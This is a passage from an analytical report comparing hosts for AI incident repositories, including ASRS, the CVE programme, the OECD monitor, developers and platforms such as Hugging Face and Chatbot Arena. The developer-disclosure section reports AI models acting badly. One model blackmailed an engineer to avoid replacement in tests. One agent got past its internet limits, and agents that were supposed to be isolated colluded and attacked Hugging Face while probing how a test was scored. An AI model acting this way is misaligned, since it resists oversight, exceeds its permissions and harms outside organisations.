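A regulator may also have its own reasons to withhold a report. The FDA had allowed the staplers in its hidden reports onto the market, so each malfunction raised questions about its supervision as well as the manufacturer's product. The FDA therefore had less reason than an outsider to reconsider the arrangement, though this doesn't prove that it hid the reports to protect itself.

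The EU's amendments create a similar conflict. The AI Office is now responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale, where the law requires an outside assessment, and it also receives reports of serious incidents involving them. Specialist companies will do the checks on its behalf. If a system passes and later injures someone, the incident report may show that the check missed a fault. The AI Office would have to decide how much to publish about its own mistake.

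Governments also use AI, so a national authority that hosted incident reports might have to publish one about a welfare agency or police force that answers to the same ministers. Under the AI Act, reports about many law enforcement systems go to national authorities rather than the AI Office.

One safeguard is to have officials who had no part in approving or buying a system decide whether to publish reports about it. Another is to have an outside auditor compare the reports received each year, including any filed under exemptions, with the entries published. The auditor should count reports about systems that the government had approved or used separately. If the host publishes 30% of those reports but 80% of the others, it should have to explain the difference to the legislature.

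## Judge a publicly funded repository run by a separate body

A government can pay for a repository and have a separate body run it. People who report incidents then don't have to trust the regulator with their mistakes, and the regulator doesn't decide whether to publish reports about its own mistakes. The oldest large example is a US collection of aviation incident reports. The CVE list of software vulnerabilities has a similar structure but nearly lost its funding in 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor answers to dozens of governments.

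### Why the aviation regulator handed over its reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

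The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, many in aviation were still wary because the agency that collected reports of their mistakes could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA still funds the system, NASA hosts it, and a contractor does the daily work.

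### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer misreads an instruction, flies 400 feet too low for a minute, and reports it on a form with an identification strip for her name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, who may be experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send a warning without names to someone who can fix it. If other people have reported the same event, the analysts combine the reports into one record.

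The analysts choose some reports for full analysis and may phone the reporter to clarify details, but only while they still have the strip. NASA then returns the strip to her as proof that she filed, removes anything that could identify her, adds the coded record to a public database, and destroys the original report. NASA therefore can't give her name to anyone who later demands it.

Her legal protection comes from the FAA's policy circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will not ask NASA who she is or use her report to penalise her. If it learns of the mistake some other way, such as from radar, it can still investigate and find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was her first in five years. She must also prove that she filed within 10 days of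 the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

These promises have different legal weight. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, but the waiver of penalties is only agency policy. The circular states that it does not have the force of law. The FAA could probably narrow the waiver without NASA's agreement. In a 2025 filing to renew the scheme's official approval, NASA warned that removing the protections would cause a significant loss of safety data.

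The scheme excludes accidents and crimes altogether. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them, with the names left in. A pilot who reports an accident believing the form is confidential therefore identifies herself to her regulator. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, the scheme's defence of its approach, argues that voluntary systems usually have to exclude criminal and intentionally unsafe acts. That is reasonable, but any host with similar exceptions should print them above the box for the reporter's name.

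The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA funds the programme, so it is not a neutral judge, but a known breach would probably have discouraged reporting, and the number of reports has kept growing.

### How many reports, and at what cost

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million. NASA says ASRS usually receives over 10,000 a month, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026.

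Airlines now forward about 85% of these reports to NASA from their own reporting schemes. In its 2025 filing, NASA expects up to 126,000 reports a year, of which 107,100 would come from airlines, 18,660 through the website and 240 on paper. A separate host probably matters most to private pilots and employees of small companies, who may have no other confidential scheme to use.

The filing gives the cost of processing reports as about $3 million a year "for each program", meaning ASRS and a smaller system for railways. Nearly all of it pays for labour. That is about $24 a report for ASRS, and would be $750 a report for the rail system, which expects only 4,000 reports a year. According to NASA, the contract that covers both is worth up to $38.4 million over about five years, which is roughly consistent with the filing's figure.

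At $24 a report, NASA can't analyse every report in depth. Linda Connell, then the system's director, said in an old interview with InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that staff fully processed only 20% of reports. That share may have changed since, but her account shows how a funder can limit what reaches the public without altering any records.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard either. It sends alerts, more than 8,150 of them by April 2026, and the recipients decide what to do. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots might miss in bad weather. From 2014 to 2023, 296 of the 1,556 alerts that NASA lists by subject concerned air traffic control procedures, operations or equipment. The FAA runs most US air traffic control, so it has been paying NASA to alert it to problems in its own operations.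 A regulator that hosted the reports itself might have been slower to pass some of them on.

### What the counts can't measure

The reports are poor evidence of how often something happens. The FAA says that nobody investigates the reports, apart from the alerts. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. Some people have never heard of the scheme, some don't think their incident was serious enough to report, and others report mainly to protect themselves from a penalty. The FAA generally advises against using the data to work out trends or the relative frequency of different events.

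Changes in the yearly total don't reliably show whether flying has become safer. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. The total can also rise when flying is no more dangerous, for example when another airline starts forwarding its employees' reports.

But one report can be enough to reveal a hazard. In 2023, an alert described a navigation point near Chicago where the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction without needing to know how many crews had noticed it.

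### A copy that attracted few railways

The rail system, C3RS, which NASA runs along similar lines for the Federal Railroad Administration, suggests that having NASA as host is not enough to ensure this success. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined, according to a 2022 government report cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, and some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

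One likely reason is that rail workers' protection depends on their employer signing an agreement with the regulator, while a pilot can report to NASA whether or not her airline approves. A trusted host may be necessary for candid reports, but it was not enough in rail. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA with involving the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, and they doubt that its voluntary approach would transfer easily to AI.

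### The CVE list and its single contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives a number to each publicly disclosed software flaw. Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords on many websites in 2014, is CVE-2014-0160. The number lets a software maker, a company that sells security scanners and a hospital's IT department check that they are discussing the same problem.

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, has run the programme since 1999. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, pays for it. A board of people from industry, government and research advises on its direction. Hundreds of organisations assign the numbers, and many of them are software makers that number flaws in their own products.

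On 15 April 2025, news spread that MITRE's contract would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but get no new entries after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). CISA was facing deep cuts to its own budget and staff at the time. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved 1,000 CVE numbers as a stopgap, enough for about a week of new entries at that year's pace.

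Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA extended the contract late that night. CISA could act quickly because the $57.8 million contract already included an option to extend it until 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA could use the option without anyone else's consent, as CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE* notes, but it could also have let the contract lapse.

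MITRE was a separate body with long experience and users around the world, but none of this protected its budget. Because the programme had one funder, it would score 1, the highest possible value, on the concentration index used earlier for a nonprofit's funding. Other organisations had complete copies of the old entries, so only the supply of new ones was at risk.

### Attempts at a replacement

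The next day, several members of the CVE board launched the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to keep the programme stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). They had been planning it for about a year. Energy Central's blog post *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* later claimed that the foundation had secured more than enough money to take over and that CISA was resisting, but both claims remain unconfirmed.

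Besides money, the foundation faced two other difficulties. MITRE owned the CVE trademark, and the organisations that assign CVE numbers would have had to recognise the foundation's authority. A contract for a new repository should specify who keeps the name and who may continue the numbering if the operator changes.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, as a 2022 EU directive required. The database assigns its own number to each flaw and shows the CVE number alongside. This makes it a useful second source, but it takes much of its content from the CVE list, so it would have had less to publish if CVE had stopped. In April 2025, CIRCL, a security centre in Luxembourg, introduced GCVE, a system that lets approved organisations issue numbers without waiting for a central body. This increases the risk that two organisations will number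 the same flaw separately.

### The position in late 2026

The March 2026 deadline passed without a crisis. The CVE board heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to meeting minutes cited in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called the programme "fully funded". Unnamed sources told CSO Online that the programme had become a protected line in CISA's budget rather than a discretionary item. That would make an accidental lapse less likely, but CISA's own budget still depends on Congress.

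Some in Congress wanted a firmer basis for the programme. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their concern is reasonable if a law fixes the format of entries or the membership of the board, but a law could instead guarantee funding and a notice period and leave such details to the programme.

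A guaranteed place in CISA's budget would also tie the programme more closely to CISA. In September, CISA published a framework for improving the quality of CVE data. Its proposed measures include how quickly the programme makes governance decisions and how many conflicts of interest it identifies and resolves (SC Media, *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise*, 2026). The framework sets no targets or deadlines. Experts quoted in Starks (2026), *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures for judging progress.

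The programme needs to improve quickly, because AI tools are helping people find flaws faster. It published more than 67,000 entries between 1 January and 18 September 2026, or about 257 a day (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). One forecast puts the total for the year at 96,000.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

A CVE entry may contain little more than a number, a short description and some links. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, adds a severity score and a standard identifier for each affected product. A hospital can use the identifiers to match new flaws automatically against its own list of software, instead of having someone read the entries.

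In February 2024, NIST abruptly slowed this work. It blamed the growing number of vulnerabilities and "a change in interagency support". VulnCheck found that NIST had not analysed 11,885 (93%) of the 12,720 new entries added between 12 February and 20 May. NIST hired a contractor and said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of September. On 21 September, VulnCheck counted 18,358 entries still unanalysed, about 72% of those added since the slowdown began.

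NIST had returned to roughly its old pace by March 2025, but it said the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32% in 2024. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NVD figures cited by Infosecurity Magazine. In the first quarter of 2026, they were a third higher than a year earlier.

All this began while MITRE's contract was in force and CVE numbers were coming out normally. Because the work was split between MITRE and NIST, users depended on two budgets, and trouble with either could leave them with incomplete records. A count of published entries would have looked healthy throughout 2024, so the funder of a repository should ask how many entries staff can check in a month and what happens if submissions double.

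### Who can influence the OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor has no people who submit reports to protect, because it works from published news articles. A source's safety depends on the journalist rather than the OECD.

The monitor has support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, but it also depends on the OECD's 38 member countries, which fund the organisation that runs it. The United States contributes the most, roughly a fifth of the core budget. If it withdrew, the monitor would probably survive if the other members considered it worth keeping. They might not, because it would be competing with the OECD's work on tax, trade and education for a smaller budget.

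Member governments influence the monitor mainly through its rules. Their representatives set the OECD's budget and programme of work, usually by consensus. A committee of national delegates approves papers on digital policy, including those that define an AI incident. A government that wanted fewer entries about its police could argue for a narrower definition of harm. Governments have no obvious role in sorting individual articles, so a government that wanted to change a single entry would have to pressure OECD staff.

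The World Bank's experience shows that such pressure can work. In 2021, a law firm hired by the bank found that staff had altered data to improve China's position in the *Doing Business 2018* ranking, after pressure from the bank's leadership. At the time, the bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, rejected the findings about her role, and the bank ended the ranking. The OECD's monitor doesn't rank countries, which gives governments less reason to interfere. The OECD could also publish a log of every manual change and who asked for it.

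### What the common reporting framework adds

In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The framework is a shared form, not a new collection of incident reports. Governments can adopt it, add their own questions and keep their own laws on who has to report.

A common form is useful because reports about the same AI system can end up in many places. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even within the EU, the authorities that receive reports under the AI Act have no mandate to consolidate them. If a medical chatbot gives the same dangerous advice in Germany and Japan, an analyst can match the two reports when both authorities record the system, date, type of harm and severity in the same way. But the analyst may never connect them if one authority files its report under "medical device" and the other under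 "consumer complaint", with different names for the product.

But a form doesn't oblige developers to report, and the OECD has no power to demand reports. Two governments could also use identical forms and keep every report secret.

### Who holds the money, the reports and the right to remove

| | **ASRS** | **CVE list** | **OECD monitor** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can end the funding** | The FAA, or Congress | CISA, or Congress | OECD members through the budget; the McGovern Foundation for its own support |
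| **Who can see the raw reports** | NASA and its contractor until they destroy them; government agencies if a report concerns a crime or accident | Whoever receives the report and assigns the number, often the software's maker | Anyone with access to the news articles |
| **Who can order a removal** | NASA | The organisation that assigned the number, with appeals to the programme; a rejected number stays visible | The OECD |

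In the CVE programme, the subject of a report may also control the entry. In 2023, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used program curl, asked MITRE to reject an entry about an old bug that he said was not a security problem. MITRE kept the entry but marked it as disputed. Early the next year, the curl project became one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, so it now has the first say on flaws in its own code. This lets the people who know the code best make the decisions, but a less scrupulous company could use the same position to play down a flaw, so the right of appeal is essential.

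NASA's separation from the FAA has protected reporters because the FAA agreed not to ask for names and NASA doesn't keep them. The separation gives ASRS no comparable protection against a budget cut. The FAA could in principle stop paying, much as CISA could have stopped paying MITRE, and an earlier agreement between the FAA and NASA included a termination clause. Anyone setting up a similar repository should read the funding agreement as closely as the confidentiality rules, and check how much notice the funder must give and whether it must pay for an orderly handover.

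CISA extended MITRE's contract within hours of a public outcry from companies that use CVE numbers every day. Far fewer organisations depend on any AI incident repository, so if one suddenly lost its funding, much of the industry might not notice until someone looked for a recent entry.

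## Judge a developer or commercial platform as host

In the CVE programme, software makers can assign identifiers to flaws in their own code. A developer that hosts records about its own models has a similar conflict of interest, but it already holds evidence that a nonprofit would have to request and a regulator would have to demand. Commercial platforms such as Hugging Face and Chatbot Arena mostly publish results about other companies' models. For a platform, the more important considerations are who owns it, who its customers are, and how long it will keep running a service that earns no money.

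### What developers can see and publish

When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, its developer usually has the logs and system details that public databases lack. Unlike an editor working from a news story, the developer can search other conversations for the same fault and change the model within hours.

A developer can explain why it released a faulty update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. The company released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model excessively flattering. Users had already noticed the flattery, but OpenAI then disclosed that some of its own testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because the test scores and a trial with users looked good. Engineers at other companies could learn more from that disclosure than from hundreds of screenshots of the model flattering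 users.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, usually when they release the model. Some of the results are unflattering. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a fictional scenario in which an engineer was about to replace the model. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when it was told its replacement shared its values. Outsiders could not have found this before the release unless Anthropic gave them access.

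The developer decides whether to publish a model card and when. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short first model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Developers also choose their own tests and scoring methods, which makes their cards hard to compare. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 30% of attempts. A developer that scores single attempts will report 30%, while one that counts a success in any of five attempts will report about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), if the attempts are independent. A repository that copied both figures into one column would make equally capable models look very different.

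### What developers tell each other

Some information passes between developers without reaching the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models, attempts to attack or misuse them, and abilities that could cause great damage.

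This makes sense for security, because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's, but it does little for anyone else. The Forum publishes general papers on testing and security, but it has no equivalent of NASA's public database of anonymised reports. A hospital that uses a member's model may never hear of a flaw that five competing developers have known about for months. The Forum could reduce this gap by publishing a short, anonymised description of each flaw once members have fixed it.

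### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

If developers see events first and report them candidly, they should usually be the first to tell the public. Several incidents that became public in 2026 allow a rough check of this.

The longest delay concerned a ChatGPT user in Canada whom OpenAI banned in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed alerting the police, but the company decided the conversations did not show an imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and The Wall Street Journal reported the earlier ban later that month.

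Google's case became public in March 2026, when a father sued the company, alleging that conversations with its Gemini chatbot had driven his son to suicide the previous October. Google said that Gemini had told the son it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. The same month, The Information reported that a Meta employee had followed an internal AI agent's advice and exposed company and user data to colleagues without permission to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data.

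Anthropic itself announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed its own incident within five days. On 20 September, an agent had got past the limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

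The table adds OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and its agents' use of a German wiki. A dash means the date or reason is unknown.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Public knew | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** banned user in Canada | June 2025 | June 2025 | February 2026 | A mass shooting, then a press report |
| **Google:** alleged role of Gemini in a suicide | October 2025 | – | March 2026 | A lawsuit |
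| **Meta:** data exposed inside the company | March 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | A press report |
| **Anthropic:** three organisations breached | From April 2026 | – | 30 July 2026 | – |
| **OpenAI:** German wiki | 11 May to 2 July 2026 | – | – | Discovery by outside researchers |
| **OpenAI:** attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face's own disclosure |
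| **OpenAI:** agent past its internet limits | 20 September 2026 | – | By 25 September 2026 | OpenAI's own report |

The developer appears to have disclosed the incident first in only two of the seven cases, Anthropic's in July and OpenAI's in September. Seven prominent cases can't establish how often this happens. They also leave out any incidents that developers noticed and kept quiet, and counting those would make developers' record look worse.

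Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. That admission may have led Anthropic to check its own tests, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Either way, at least one of the breaches had gone unreported for months.

The attack on Hugging Face also weakens the claim that developers see events first. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face had noticed the break-in first but did not know who was behind it. According to Nolan's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (2026), it went to the local police before it learned that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's records later explained what had happened. A repository that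 accepted reports only from developers would have had nothing about the attack for at least a week after it ended.

Four of the seven entries for when the developer learned of the incident are blank. Outsiders can rarely find this date, but it shows whether a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to admit it. A host that accepts developers' reports should therefore require them to include the date.

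### Letting outsiders read the records

OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published theirs the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers.

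Normally only the developer can see an agent's reasoning, so METR presumably relied on records from OpenAI. METR could still reach its own conclusions about the agents' motives, and readers could compare them with OpenAI's. This is considerably better than an account that only the company has checked.

It took about six weeks, which is reasonable for that many messages, but readers still have to trust that the records were complete. They also can't assume the next developer will be as willing to share its records, particularly if they show that managers ignored a warning. A developer could commit in advance to having any incident above a certain severity investigated by a named outsider who is free to publish.

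### The end of Papers with Code

Meta's closure of Papers with Code is a warning about neglect more than censorship. The site linked machine learning papers to their code and had thousands of leaderboards that ranked models by results reported in papers. In 2019, Facebook (now Meta) bought the small start-up that had built it.

This arrangement looked good for years because the site was free, its data had an open licence, and a wealthy company paid the bills. But in July 2025, after users had complained of errors and spam, Meta shut the site down with little warning. Its web addresses began redirecting to a GitHub page, so links in older papers no longer led to the cited leaderboards. Hugging Face started a page of trending papers as a successor, but it did not initially replace the leaderboards.

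Nobody has shown that Meta closed the site to hide poor results for its own models. A simpler explanation is that maintaining it brought Meta little benefit. Meta could have afforded to run the site for decades, so the funding calculation used earlier for a nonprofit would have been misleading. For a company, it is more useful to ask which manager pays for the repository and what the company would lose by closing it.

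Copies of the data survived because of the open licence, but the links remained broken. A developer that offers to host a repository should promise a notice period, perhaps a year, and agree to hand over the web address as well as the files.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face ended its own leaderboard more carefully. From 2023, its staff used the company's computers to test open models, which anyone can download. They ran the same tests with the same settings on every model, so the scores were much easier to compare than those in system cards or on Papers with Code.

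A dispute soon after the launch showed why the settings mattered. Hugging Face scored Meta's largest LLaMA model at about 49% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but Meta had reported about 64%. Hugging Face found that the difference came from the testing software. One version asked the model to choose among the letters A to D, while another compared the probabilities of the full written answers. Hugging Face published its analysis and changed its method, as a good host should when a developer's figure conflicts with its own.

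Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models. Its staff explained that the tests were becoming obsolete and might encourage developers to improve the wrong abilities. They left the detailed results online.

That decision was defensible, but it was Hugging Face's alone. A researcher who wanted to follow progress on the same tests for ten years could not have made the company continue. The leaderboard also covered only open models, so it could not compare them with the closed models that most people used.

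### Chatbot Arena and private testing

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, relies on votes instead of fixed tests. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. A model rated *d* points higher than another should win about 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, which is about 52% for a 17-point lead and about 64% for a 100-point lead.

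*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether all developers competed on equal terms. It used data on about two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The data came from public sources, from the developer Cohere's own participation, and from sampling the site and asking models to identify themselves.

Singh and colleagues found that a few developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Chance alone can raise the highest of many scores. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the highest score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high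 on average.

The site also distributed its data unevenly. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open models together received 29.7%. Developers can train on the questions their models receive. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the operators had silently retired 205 models, although the official list of retired models had only 47.

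The operators, by then known as LMArena, disputed much of this. They said the paper undercounted open models, which they put at about 41% of the total. They also pointed out that an AI model grades ArenaHard, so the training result did not show that human voters would respond the same way. They said that every provider could test models privately, that they had announced this policy in March 2024, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. They also argued that a developer's private versions really differ in quality, so the best one may deserve its score.

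Both sides are partly right, because some of the gain from choosing the best of 27 versions is real and some is luck. New votes after the release would remove the luck if the operators discarded the earlier ones. Cohere, which employed several of the paper's authors, competes on the site and so had an interest in the outcome, but much of the paper's evidence came from data that others could check. LMArena accepted one recommendation, to change how it chose models for contests.

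New votes would not fix the problem that arose with Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta advertised the LMArena score of an experimental version, which ranked second. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as expected, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and tightened its rules. It corrected the record quickly, but Meta had already announced the better score.

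LMArena has since become more dependent on the companies it ranks. The project became a company in 2025 and began selling evaluations to developers later that year. In January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. Its customers want trustworthy rankings, because a high place on a discredited site is worth little, but each also wants to rank above its competitors. LMArena could help readers judge whether these interests affect the rankings by listing its customers next to them, along with the number of private versions each developer has tested.

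### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores open models, test datasets and evaluation results, including those of Every Eval Ever. On 2 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed an agreement to buy the company. Nvidia announced the price the next day as $12,930,300,000. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that about $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's stockholders and up to about $1.0 billion in equity to employees who join Nvidia.

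Hugging Face previously avoided depending on one owner. Nolan writes that in 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. Its 2023 funding round included three of Nvidia's competitors, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). The sale would remove a safeguard, because if one chipmaker had tried to turn the platform to its own advantage, the others would have had a reason to object and some influence as shareholders.

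The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue of roughly $150 million, so Nvidia probably expects the platform to help the rest of its business. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, thinks the aim is to protect chip sales. He estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies, and cheap open models could create more customers. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, pointed out that Nvidia would also know weeks before everyone else which models and datasets were becoming popular.

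Nvidia is also a developer. It has put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face and calls itself the platform's largest contributor. It has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. After the sale, Nvidia would own the platform and have an interest in the results for its own models, those of companies it part-owns and those of competitors.

Suppose a university used Hugging Face to publish a test in which one of Nvidia's models gave dangerous medical advice. Nvidia would be only the infrastructure provider, and deleting the record would be foolish because people would notice. But it could rank the record lower in searches or respond slowly when the university reported a technical fault, and outsiders would find either much harder to detect.

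### What Nvidia has promised

When Nvidia notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission of the deal, it committed in the filing to keep the platform open, to let people upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and to keep supporting other companies' chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also promised in his announcement that nobody would need Nvidia's computing power to use Hugging Face, but the filing doesn't include that promise, according to *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page by Inside the Suits that tracks the promises.

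IBTimes Australia quotes the filing as promising openness "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices". Those practices already include removing some material, so Nvidia could tighten the rules without clearly breaking its promise. The promises also don't cover how the platform ranks search results, displays evaluation scores or handles complaints about them. Huang said in his announcement that Nvidia could help improve model evaluation, which would give it a larger role in the results.

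Users would struggle to enforce these promises. A company that knowingly misleads investors in a filing can face penalties, but those penalties may not apply when a later chief executive abandons a promise that was sincere when made. Someone whose dataset Nvidia removed would probably have to rely on the platform's terms of service, which companies can usually change. None of the four promises, as reported, has an end date or names an outsider who could enforce it.

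Taha (2026) reports in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the goal was to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team". SiliconANGLE asked whether his team would keep the right to set the platform's policies independently. A separate board with outside members and sole authority over removals would be a better safeguard than Delangue's intentions, since Nvidia could replace him.

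### Where the deal stands

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. On 28 October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described a US Justice Department inquiry into the deal. Officials had asked whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department routinely asks other companies about proposed mergers, so its questions may not lead to any action.

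If the department objected, Nvidia might agree to conditions that a court could enforce. But competition lawyers would focus on whether AMD's customers could use the platform as easily as Nvidia's, and they might not think to protect a critical test result.

Huang resigned two weeks after news of the inquiry. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board accepted his resignation after a disclosure about personal behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, and that the board said it did not intend to reinstate him. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. Inside the Suits notes that the filing about his departure did not mention Hugging Face. The three promises in the September filing still stand as company statements, and so does the fourth, because it also appeared on Nvidia's website. But Huang was the main champion of open models at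 Nvidia, and his permanent successor may have other priorities.

Pragya (2026) reports in *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* that Delangue said Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI, but that the company gave no details about the deal or its talks with Kress. Anyone who keeps a repository on Hugging Face therefore has some months before a change of owner, which is enough time to copy it in full to another provider's servers and register a web address that doesn't belong to Hugging Face.

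### MLCommons and shared rules

An industry consortium can keep one company from controlling the results. MLCommons, a nonprofit, began in 2020 with more than 50 founding members and a board that included people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia. It manages MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models.

Companies run the MLPerf tests themselves under shared rules. Before MLCommons publishes the results, participating companies can inspect one another's submissions and object to any that break the rules. If Nvidia used a forbidden shortcut, Intel would have the expertise to find it and a commercial reason to complain. The conflict of interest becomes a useful check because speed is easy to define and one company's gain is another's loss.

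Competitors have less reason to police each other on safety. They may all prefer an easy test, since a public scandal about one chatbot can damage trust in the rest. MLCommons's safety benchmark, AILuminate, deals with part of this problem by hiding its official test prompts from developers. The first full version, released in December 2024, used about 12,000 of these prompts across 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm.

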